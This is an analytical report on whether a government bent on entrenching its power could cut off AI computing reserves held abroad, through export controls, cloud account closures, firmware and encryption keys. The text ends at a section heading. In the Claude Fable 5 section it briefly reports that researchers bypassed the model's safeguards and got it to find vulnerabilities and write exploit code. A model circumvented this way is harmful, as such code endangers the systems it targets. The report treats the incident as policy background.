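# Could a hostile supplier government shut down AI compute held abroad?

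## What a compute reserve abroad is and who might cut it off

An offshore reserve is AI computing capacity held outside a country so that people elsewhere can keep using it if that country falls under a ruler whom nobody can remove. The worry is that AI could weaken a check on rulers, who have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse orders. *AI-enabled coups*, which summarizes a report on how a small group might seize power, notes that even dictators rely on others today. It names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to stage such a coup. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI surveillance might make an "unshakable totalitarian regime" possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that a company or country at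 the technological frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance.

An "entrencher" is a ruler, regime or company that tries to make its hold on power permanent. The term describes a hypothetical role, not any present government. If an entrencher controls the strong AI systems at home, machines abroad might still let other governments, exiled institutions, firms and researchers run capable models of their own, for example to defend their networks or to keep an economy going without the entrencher's services. At best, a reserve would give other people something to defend themselves and bargain with, but it would not remove anyone from power.

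A supplier government is one whose law binds the makers of the reserve's chips, software or equipment. The host country is where the reserve is physically located. The entrencher may be a supplier government or may control one. If so, it has ways to stop, shrink or weaken the reserve from outside, which are called levers. The cut-off is the moment it uses one or more of them.

### What an AI data center contains

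The costly part is the accelerator, a chip for AI computation such as Nvidia's H100. *Operational Risks in Grid Integration of Large Data Center Loads* (2025) describes a typical server with eight H100s, which are connected by Nvidia's NVLink and each have high-bandwidth memory to supply data quickly. The server also contains ordinary processors, storage and cooling. Network switches connect cabinets of servers so that thousands of accelerators can work on one model.

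Several layers of software make this hardware usable. Firmware, the low-level software stored on a device, starts and controls each component. Drivers let the operating system send work to the accelerators. The control plane, a layer above the drivers, is the software a cloud operator uses to manage accounts, permissions and machines. A fault or deliberate block at any of these layers can make a working chip unusable. For example, an accelerator with corrupted firmware may not start, and an operator can lock a user out of a working cluster by closing their account.

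A compute reserve also needs a building with power and cooling equipment. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) lists a utility connection, transformers, switchgear, backup generators, and uninterruptible power supplies, which carry the load until the generators start. For cooling, it lists chillers, cooling towers, pumps, heat exchangers and pipes. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes how a modern site uses such equipment. Coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, and chillers then expel that heat outdoors. Power comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, with diesel generators for emergencies. The outdoor cooling equipment is so bulky that the site can be identified in satellite images, so anyone planning a large reserve should assume that the entrencher knows where it is.

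### The reference reserve

How long spare parts or diesel would last depends on the size of the site. The reference case is a reserve of 100,000 H100-class accelerators drawing about 150 megawatts (MW), half the size of the AI company xAI's Colossus cluster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identified Colossus as the world's leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, with 200,000 chips, a power requirement of about 300 MW and $7 billion of hardware.

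Calculating from the chips' power draw gives nearly the same answer. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 MW. Pilz and colleagues multiply by 2.03 for the other equipment in the servers and the network, then by 1.10 for cooling and electrical losses, which yields 156 MW. Epoch AI uses a total multiplier of 2.44 for Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, mainly because it assumes much heavier cooling and electrical losses at peak load. That multiplier would give 171 MW for the H100s. So 150 MW is slightly low for the peak but high for an ordinary day, since Epoch AI finds that large sites typically average 60–80% of their capacity.

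To turn chips into cabinets, *AI Sovereignty* (2026) supplies the usual packing: at most four eight-chip servers in each.

| Quantity | Reference reserve | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000, H100-class | Half of Colossus |
| Peak power | About 150 MW | Half of Colossus |
| Average power | 90–120 MW | 60–80% of peak |
| Servers | 12,500 | Eight accelerators each |
| Cabinets | About 3,100 | 32 accelerators each |
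| Hardware cost | About $3.5 billion, uncertain by a factor of three | Half of the estimate by Pilz and colleagues |

At that density, each cabinet draws roughly 45 kilowatts (kW), and sources disagree about whether air cooling is enough. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) says air cooling alone fails beyond roughly 20–30 kW per cabinet, while *AI Sovereignty* treats liquid cooling as a requirement only above 100 kW. A builder of H100-class machines can therefore probably choose whether to use liquid cooling. Spreading the servers over more cabinets takes more floor space but leaves fewer specialized cooling parts to replace.

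A reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents is less than 1% of the world's stock, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts at roughly 15 million delivered by late 2025. It is still a lot for a single user. According to Epoch AI, xAI trained its Grok 4 model on about that many. DevelopmentAid's *EIB and European Commission team up to finance AI gigafactories* reports that each of the European Union's planned "gigafactories" will run about 100,000 of the most advanced chips, which would be considerably more powerful than H100s. The EU presents these sites as capacity for European industry and science, and nobody has proposed them as insurance against an entrencher. But they may also rely on foreign suppliers. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* notes that the European Commission has signed letters of intent for hardware with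 AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all of them American.

### Three possible entrenchers

An entrencher who governs the country of the chip designers and cloud firms has the most ways to cut off a reserve. Such a ruler can forbid exports, order cloud firms to drop a customer, and press chip designers to withhold updates. If that country is the United States, these orders could reach far abroad, because three American companies hold more than two-thirds of Europe's cloud market, as Semafor reports. The ruler would also start with most of the machines. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the United States hosts about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, although the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues caution that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, because customers can reach many of these systems from anywhere through the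 cloud. Outsiders may therefore lose access to machines in the entrencher's country, and the entrencher's own firms may control machines in the country that hosts the reserve.

An entrencher who governs a country that makes components or materials (memory chips, lithography machines, specialty chemicals, transformers) usually cannot close an account or alter an H100's firmware, but can refuse to sell. That refusal may be hard to work around, because *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds in its study of supply-chain chokepoints that concentration rises upstream from AI models towards their inputs. Chips that are already installed keep running.

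The remaining case is an entrencher who controls a single company. A chip designer or cloud firm can act on its own products within hours, without passing a law, and some firms have a very large share of the market. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) cites an estimate by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that Nvidia accounts for 40% of the capital spending of the major cloud providers and about 80% among other operators of AI infrastructure. But the same article reports that Huang got his post back in November 2026 after President Trump intervened. This suggests that a corporate entrencher would need its home government's consent, or at least its inaction, and that a government able to influence who runs the company may not need to seize it.

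### Stocks, flows and speed

A stock is what the reserve already has, such as installed chips, spare parts, diesel in the tank, and copies of software and trained models. A flow is what must keep arriving, such as security updates, replacement parts, fuel, electricity and new chips. When an outsider cuts off a flow, the reserve has to use the matching stock, which lasts for roughly its size divided by the rate of use. For example, a site that has 600 spare power supplies and uses 50 a month (invented numbers) can replace failed units for a year before any server has to stay off.

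A reserve of chips is a stock, but the chips can be designed to depend on a continuing flow of authorizations. Hendrycks and colleagues propose accelerators that need a new cryptographic authorization at regular intervals and disable themselves without it. The stated purpose is to make stolen or smuggled chips useless to terrorists and rogue states. However, an offshore reserve of 100,000 such chips would work only until the latest authorization expired. Because the proposal relies on firmware updates and needs no physical redesign, it could in principle extend to chips that are already installed, if their operator accepts the update.

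Other measures act on future sites. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that on 20 November the president threatened "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centers abroad, saying it would preserve America's lead over China. He gave no details and had not yet told his own officials. Such a tax could slow or prevent the next data center abroad but would not affect the chips in an existing one. Rules on access can also affect machines that are already running. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* mentions rules, issued the same week, that restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers in order to limit China's ability to train its best models on them.

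A lever's speed matters as much as its strength, the share of the reserve it could disable. Suppose that one lever would idle a third of the reserve tonight and another would idle all of it in four years. The host country could use those four years to find other suppliers, train staff, strip some servers to repair others, or negotiate, but it could respond to the faster lever only with what it had prepared beforehand. The effect also depends on how long the entrencher needs. If the struggle at home is over within six months, a lever that takes years to work comes too late to affect the outcome, though the lever may still help the winner stay in place afterwards. But even a reserve that survives for only ninety days gives its users time to copy their models and data to other machines.

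One advantage of slow levers is that the entrencher can use them early. A government might let deliveries of spare parts dwindle for years, for reasons that look commercial, before anyone abroad thinks of it as an entrencher.

### Three ways of holding a reserve

Which ways of cutting off compute would work depends heavily on who controls access to it. *Buying a Data Center Doesn't Make You Sovereign* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, offers a practical test: what still runs when a foreign supplier refuses to cooperate?

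In a rented reserve, a foreign cloud firm owns the machines and runs the control plane, the software that manages them, while the users have accounts. They can use the chips only as long as the firm gives them access. The host country could send police to seize the building, but it would then have the servers without the passwords, the management software or the people who know how to run them.

In a vendor-managed reserve, a local company or government owns the building and the chips, while the vendor's staff or software runs them. The vendor typically keeps administrator rights and delivers the updates. If it withdraws, the chips are still there, but keeping them running depends on whether local engineers can take over the controls before something important fails or a licence lapses.

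In a self-run reserve, local owners employ local staff who hold the administrator keys, operate their own control plane and keep spare parts, fuel and copies of the software on site. This costs more, and some of the money goes to parts that are never used. No staffing policy can remove the reserve's dependence on foreign suppliers for accelerators and their firmware.

Real projects often mix these forms. According to The National, Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, involves the local company G42 as well as OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Classifying such a site requires knowing who holds the administrator rights, which isn't clear from a list of partners.

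### What "neutralized" could mean

In the plainest sense, a reserve is neutralized when it stops running because it has no power, no working firmware, or no way for users to log in. A reserve can also shrink as parts fail and replacements do not arrive, and over some years 100,000 accelerators could become 60,000. Whether that counts as neutralized depends on what the reserve is used for. Losing two-fifths of the chips would stretch a training run from three months to five, if nothing else went wrong, but would hardly matter to someone who needs a few thousand chips to run a finished model.

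The reserve could also become irrelevant while every chip still works, because the entrencher's machines have grown and the reserve has not. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers rose 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. The reference reserve had about half the leader's performance in March 2025; if the trend holds, it will have 8% in March 2027 and about 3% a year later. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This growth is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the reserve to train models that rival the entrencher's. Epoch AI projects that two years after Grok 4 the largest training run will need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, 25 times the whole reserve. The growth is a smaller problem for running existing models, provided that users have lawful copies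 of good ones.

Finally, the entrencher may deter the host country from using a reserve that is fully working. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a deterrence regime in which states hold back from bids for AI dominance because rivals could sabotage their projects. An entrencher could similarly threaten a host with anything from a halt in chip deliveries to an attack on the site. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, since nothing breaks and the host just declines to run certain work or admit certain users. But the host has to believe the threat, and one that has already run its site for a month disconnected from the vendor has less reason to believe that the vendor can switch it off.

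## Find out which governments can give orders about the reserve

A host that has run its site without the vendor for a month still needs to know whose orders the vendor would obey. To find out, it can list everything the reserve needs, from accelerators to software support, and record for each item where the supplier and its ultimate parent are headquartered, where the technology came from, and where the item (or the person doing the work) is now. Each answer may point to a different government with a claim to give orders.

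Nvidia, which is based in California, designed the H100. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes it with American and Dutch machines, among others, and the memory beside it comes mostly from South Korea. If an H100 is in Norway, the Norwegian government has authority over the building and the people in it. The United States cannot send police there, but it has a legal claim over the chip through the designer, the technology and the factory's tools, and it can punish Nvidia at home. An electrical transformer from a German maker, by contrast, may have no American connection.

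### How US export law follows a chip

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS runs, apply to most commercial goods, software and technology of American origin, even after they leave the United States. A shipment from one foreign country to another is a "re-export". A change of user or use within a foreign country is an "in-country transfer". If the Norwegian owner of a cluster handed it to another Norwegian firm, that would be an in-country transfer even if no servers moved. Whether the transfer needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the user and the purpose.

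The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends the regulations to goods made abroad. It can cover a foreign-made item that is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that comes from a factory whose main equipment is itself such a product. The rule has several versions, and BIS added more in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). The version for advanced computing applies worldwide. A foreign-made AI chip that it covers remains under US jurisdiction even inside a foreign-made server (National Law Review, 2026). Since nearly every leading chip factory uses American tools, a host doesn't avoid US law just by buying from a non-US designer.

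BIS can also act against a named party. The Entity List names foreign companies and organizations that nobody may supply with covered items without a licence, which BIS often refuses. A denial order is harsher and cuts the party off from almost all trade in such items. BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular product, customer or destination. On 26 August 2022, for example, the US government told Nvidia that, effective immediately, it needed a licence to sell A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. Such a letter would probably be the quickest tool for an entrencher who wanted to stop deliveries to one reserve the same day.

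### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Until recently, renting out computing power seemed to be outside these rules. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes earlier BIS guidance that treated it as a service, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could therefore rent them in Southeast Asia.

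BIS released an interim final rule targeting remote access to GPUs on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop anyone from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries.

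The main provision is 15 CFR 744.24. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips, servers containing them, or related software to a data center outside the United States if the supplier knows that the site gives or will give restricted customers access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, times the number of bits in each operation, and the threshold applies to the sum across chips.

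A restricted customer is a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (group D:5 in the regulations). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore a restricted customer. The rule also covers customers elsewhere that train or supply models for restricted companies.

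The rule adds up the capacity that restricted customers can use across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a tenant's chips among several buildings. Data centers are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital.

Suppliers also have to investigate how the data center will be used. "Knowledge" of a forbidden use includes awareness that one is highly probable, and BIS expects a supplier to obtain the data center's own checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data center refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. Even with no restricted customers, an offshore reserve that hosts exiled institutions may have a problem, because it may want to keep its list of users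 secret from the supplier government while the supplier has to be able to show BIS how the site screens them.

### What the threshold means for 100,000 chips

At roughly 16,000 TPP per H100, 750 chips reach the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, or 0.75% of the reference reserve. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) uses the more precise figure of 15,832 and finds that 758 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers, exceed the threshold. That is about 24 of the reserve's 3,100 cabinets. With Nvidia's newer B300, 223 chips are enough.

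One restricted tenant above that level brings a licence requirement for chips destined for the data center that serves it. As worded, the provision would seem to require a licence for a supplier's next delivery to the site even if the new servers were for another customer. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to restricted customers from the rest. A reserve without such customers faces much less risk at present, since Katten notes that data centers in Europe, for example, may go on buying and running American hardware for ordinary clients.

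The licence requirement can also apply to chips already installed. Suppose the reserve bought its accelerators lawfully in 2024 and rented 500 of them to a restricted company. If it let that company use 1,000 next spring, BIS would treat the change of use as an in-country transfer that needs authorization. The requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, even an operator that had no part in importing them.

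Data centers that provided such access before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The threatened penalty would affect later deliveries, and nothing in the rule makes an installed chip stop working.

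A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the use. BIS says that these countries present a higher risk of diversion to forbidden users. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that the supplier reports the deliveries every month. A Malaysian-owned reserve would thus need a licence for new accelerators, while an American cloud firm across the road would not. (The rule also tightens checks on chip foundries, which matters for making new chips.)

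The rule targets China and other embargoed countries, but an entrencher who governed the United States could redirect it without a new law. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the current five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Moving the host country into group D:5, as BIS did with Nicaragua in 2024, would be more drastic. BIS presumptively denies licenses for most advanced chips bound for that group, and the host's companies would become restricted customers. If all 100,000 chips served those companies, the reserve would be 133 times the threshold.

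### Who supports the rule and who objects

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to close a loophole and protect America's lead in AI. This argument has some force, because a ban on sales achieves little if the same customer can rent the same chip in another country.

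Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), citing Gizmodo. If customers abroad come to see American hardware as a legal risk, they have a reason to look for other suppliers. China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. More generally, Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that export controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

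BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule already required a licence where a restricted company was the main user of a data center abroad, although the rule did not expressly mention rented computing. Lawyers object to this reading, and the National Law Review article describes it as a retroactive ban. Anyone planning a reserve therefore faces the risk that a supplier government will reinterpret an old rule after the chips have arrived.

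### ZTE in 2018

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, depended on American components. In March 2017 it settled charges over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. BIS later found that ZTE had made false statements about disciplining the employees involved. On 15 April 2018 BIS imposed a seven-year denial order, which barred American suppliers such as Qualcomm from selling to the company. On 9 May, 24 days later, ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased.

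A political bargain saved ZTE. President Trump took up the case at Xi Jinping's request, and in June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, place $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept a compliance team chosen by BIS. BIS lifted the ban on 13 July. The Senate had voted to restore it, but Congress dropped that provision from the final bill.

The ZTE case is strong evidence that a legal order can stop a company without anyone touching its equipment, but weaker evidence that an order could stop a data center. ZTE was a manufacturer and ran out of parts, whereas an installed accelerator doesn't need daily deliveries of them. The phone networks that ZTE had already sold kept running during the ban. Their owners worried about maintenance, and at the start of July BIS authorized ZTE to support existing networks for a month.

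### Nexperia in 2025

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and electronics. Its head office is in the Netherlands, but its owner, Wingtech, is a Chinese company on the Entity List. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, including Nexperia. The next day, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to stop Nexperia from moving assets or changing its management without his permission. In early October, an Amsterdam court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive.

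China responded on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting finished products. Most of Nexperia's European-made chips went to a factory in Dongguan for packaging, so European car makers soon ran short. Honda halted a plant in Mexico. Managers in China told staff they could ignore instructions from the Dutch head office. The Dutch side then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan.

The governments backed down after Trump and Xi met on 30 October. China began to exempt civilian shipments. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) paused the American ownership rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. But the chief executive remained suspended by the court, and the two halves of the company were still in dispute at the end of the year.

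Each government could control the people and factories on its own territory, but neither could make the other half of the company cooperate. A dispute over an offshore reserve might split control in a similar way. The host government would probably keep control of the building and the local engineers, while the supplier government would control the vendor's updates, spare parts and staff at home.

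### Who would obey

An order works on people who fear the penalty for disobeying it. Nvidia has its headquarters, most of its executives and much of its business in the United States, so it would almost certainly comply with a US order. A state-owned operator in the host country, with local staff and no American business, has less to lose. It may still fear losing future chip supply or access to banks. The law firm Katten already advises lenders to check data center projects for export control risks.

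Host governments often help to enforce foreign orders. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule could face import restrictions and new licence requirements. Two days after the rule's release, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there should comply and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that Malaysia also promised to tell operators not to host or serve firms that the United States had blacklisted.

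A willing government may still lack the information to enforce its rules. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that by 1 December the same minister was asking Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips, because Malaysia lacked the customer records to enforce the rule. Malaysia's willingness also has limits. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that he would accept an American condition on where US firms may export chips they make in Malaysia, but not similar conditions for companies from China or elsewhere.

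A host can go further and forbid compliance. The European Union's blocking statute of 1996 prohibits European companies from obeying certain American sanctions laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran. It does not list the chip export rules, so the EU would have to add them. The statute has a poor record. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the oil company Total and other large European firms left the country anyway, because losing access to American banks and customers would have cost them more than defying the EU. China has had similar rules since 2021 that let its commerce ministry forbid compliance with particular foreign measures.

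Direct orders have worked better. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The French government ordered one of them, Dresser France, to deliver its compressors, and the company did. The United States punished Dresser France with a denial order but lifted the pipeline sanctions that November. A government hosting a reserve could likewise order a local operator to keep the machines running, but it could not order engineers in California to write and sign a firmware update.

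American courts might slow an entrencher, although they have less room to intervene here than in most fields. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before making a rule, and from the usual grounds for judicial review. Challengers can still argue that BIS has exceeded its powers. WilmerHale sees some doubt about whether BIS has the authority for every part of the November rule, because BIS had supported a Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. In supporting it, BIS apparently assumed that regulating rented computing needed a new statute.

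Objections inside the government may not delay a rule either. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written this rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

Industry and allies have had more success than the courts. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025, amid protests from companies and partner governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. But that administration wanted to sell chips abroad, and it lifted the restrictions on ZTE and Nexperia as part of wider dealings with China. An entrencher close to permanent control at home might care much less about exports or a trade deal.

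Such an entrencher would lose leverage by ending all chip deliveries, because a host that runs its own reserve and expects no more chips has little more to lose by disobeying. The entrencher may do better to let a few shipments through and make the rest conditional on the host's obedience. If the host rents the reserve, its defiance would matter much less, because the cloud firm controls access.

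## Check who runs the cloud software and can close the accounts

A rented reserve can be in Norway, under Norwegian guard, while a company in Seattle controls who logs in. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* describes sovereignty over AI hardware as operational control, the ability to observe the system, make decisions about it, validate them and act on them locally. At most cloud sites several parties share that ability, so an assessor has to find out who holds each part and what stops working if they withdraw.

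### From the building to the encryption keys

The site is the land, the building, the power and the cooling. A landlord can withdraw it by locking out the staff or turning off the electricity, and then every machine stops. In a friendly country this is the easiest loss to reverse, because the host government can order the landlord to reopen the site or can take over the building.

The operator is the company whose staff monitor the machines, replace parts and install updates. If they leave, the machines keep running, but faults accumulate. How soon that matters depends mostly on how much the host's own engineers already know.

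The control plane handles changes that users request. If a university requests 800 accelerators, the control plane checks the account's permissions and limits, finds 100 free servers, sends a command to a small program on each to start a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and connects storage and network addresses. After that, the university's calculations don't pass through the control plane. If the link to it breaks, machines already running usually continue, but users cannot start new ones, and a machine that crashes may stay down. A training run across thousands of chips needs frequent restarts, so it might not last long.

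A hostile vendor with a working link can stop every virtual machine and delete the storage. Cutting the link does less damage, but the host has to do it before the vendor's command arrives.

When someone signs in, the identity system verifies who they are and issues a digital token that typically lasts about an hour. Programs that read stored data need tokens too. If the vendor disables the accounts, people cannot sign in again and programs fail as their tokens expire, even though every chip still works. Local engineers could wipe the servers and install their own software, but that might take weeks on 12,500 machines, and the old data could remain locked.

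Encryption can lock users out of their data. Cloud firms normally encrypt stored data with one key, then encrypt that key with a master key kept in a separate key service. When a server starts, it uses the service to decrypt the data key and holds the result in memory. If someone withdraws the master key, a running server may therefore keep working until it restarts, but then it cannot read its disks. Destroying the master key makes the data unrecoverable, even for police who have seized the disks.

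S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* calls managing encryption keys crucial because it keeps legal and operational control with the data's owner. This is a good argument for protecting secrecy but a weaker one for preventing a cut-off. A customer who holds the master key can stop the vendor from reading stored data, but the vendor can still close the customer's account. Backups help only if the customer can decrypt them without the vendor's key service.

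### Who operates AI data centers abroad

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines how much AI computing is on each country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that make the accelerators. It covers nine leading cloud providers, which together hold about 70% of the world market, using customer information on the providers' websites.

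Researchers counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of these regions, in 33 countries, had AI accelerators, and that only 24 of the countries had hardware for training models. According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, American firms run 87 of the AI regions (about two-thirds), Chinese firms 39 and European firms six, and most of the chips come from Nvidia.

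A country can do well on territory and badly on the other two measures. An OECD working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, also counts cloud regions by location, so it credits a country with machines that a foreign company could stop it from using. Such counts also treat a small region the same as a huge one. They leave out state supercomputers and private clusters, so they would miss a self-run reserve.

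In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to account for differences in data center size. They searched news, government announcements and industry reports for projects in 193 countries, up to the third quarter of 2024, and found 775 in 123 countries outside the United States. For each, they recorded who ran the site or provided its cloud services, and used the reported investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

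| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside the US and China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these account for about half of the investment because they are larger. Their share of the investment with an identified operator is about 75%, both overall and for AI. These numbers are rough because many of the projects were only plans and Chinese data were hard to find. Equinix was also counted as an operator by default, subject to a manual check. It mainly rents out space and power, so it could lock customers out of a building but usually has no control over their accounts. The figures are therefore better evidence of which government might have a legal claim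 than of which company could stop the machines.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how fast an order can close accounts abroad, although it was targeting an AI model rather than a data center. The American company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and given selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, ordering the company to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees.

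Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to the models, including Americans'. Customers who used the models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft also lost access. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Willison (2026), a software developer, timed the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came at 9:57 pm and the first error at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive. The error message included a suggestion to use an older model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warned businesses to check for internal tools that called the model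 automatically, since those could fail too.

The directive was an "is informed" letter, the tool the government had used to stop Nvidia's chip sales in 2022. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions the Commerce Department cited. One, 15 CFR 744.22, concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, so it is an odd basis for excluding every foreign national. The other, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

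Lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make it up) stay on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible, and strongest for the weights. His doubts about remote use rest partly on the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January.

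The government could answer that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of Fable's replies, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing, because BIS has said that potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied the same evening, so none of this delayed the shutdown.

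Other departments did not have to agree either. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

The two sides disagree about what provoked the letter. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

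Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also offered the government expanded early access to new models, plus staff and computing power for testing and research. On 26 June, Commerce allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

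Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June that ended the licence requirement for both models. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The timing suggests that the filter and the promises helped to end the controls, but it doesn't show which mattered more. Rozenshtein points out that the government also had a reason to settle, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. An entrencher might not care about that loss of confidence.

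For a rented reserve, five hours is a reasonable estimate of the time between an order and a shutdown, though it could be shorter. Anthropic had to withdraw a product from a very large number of people, whereas a cloud firm ordered to drop one named customer only has to disable that customer's accounts. The host might not know that an order had been issued, because BIS sends these letters privately.

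The case is poor evidence about hardware, because no accelerator stopped working. Anthropic also kept the weights throughout. A laboratory in Oslo running a downloaded model on its own servers would have lost nothing that evening. The reserve's users would be exposed to the same kind of order if they owned 100,000 chips but relied on a foreign company's hosted model, or if they ran their own model on someone else's cloud. The BIS rule on rented computing followed five months later.

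### The ICC prosecutor and Nayara Energy

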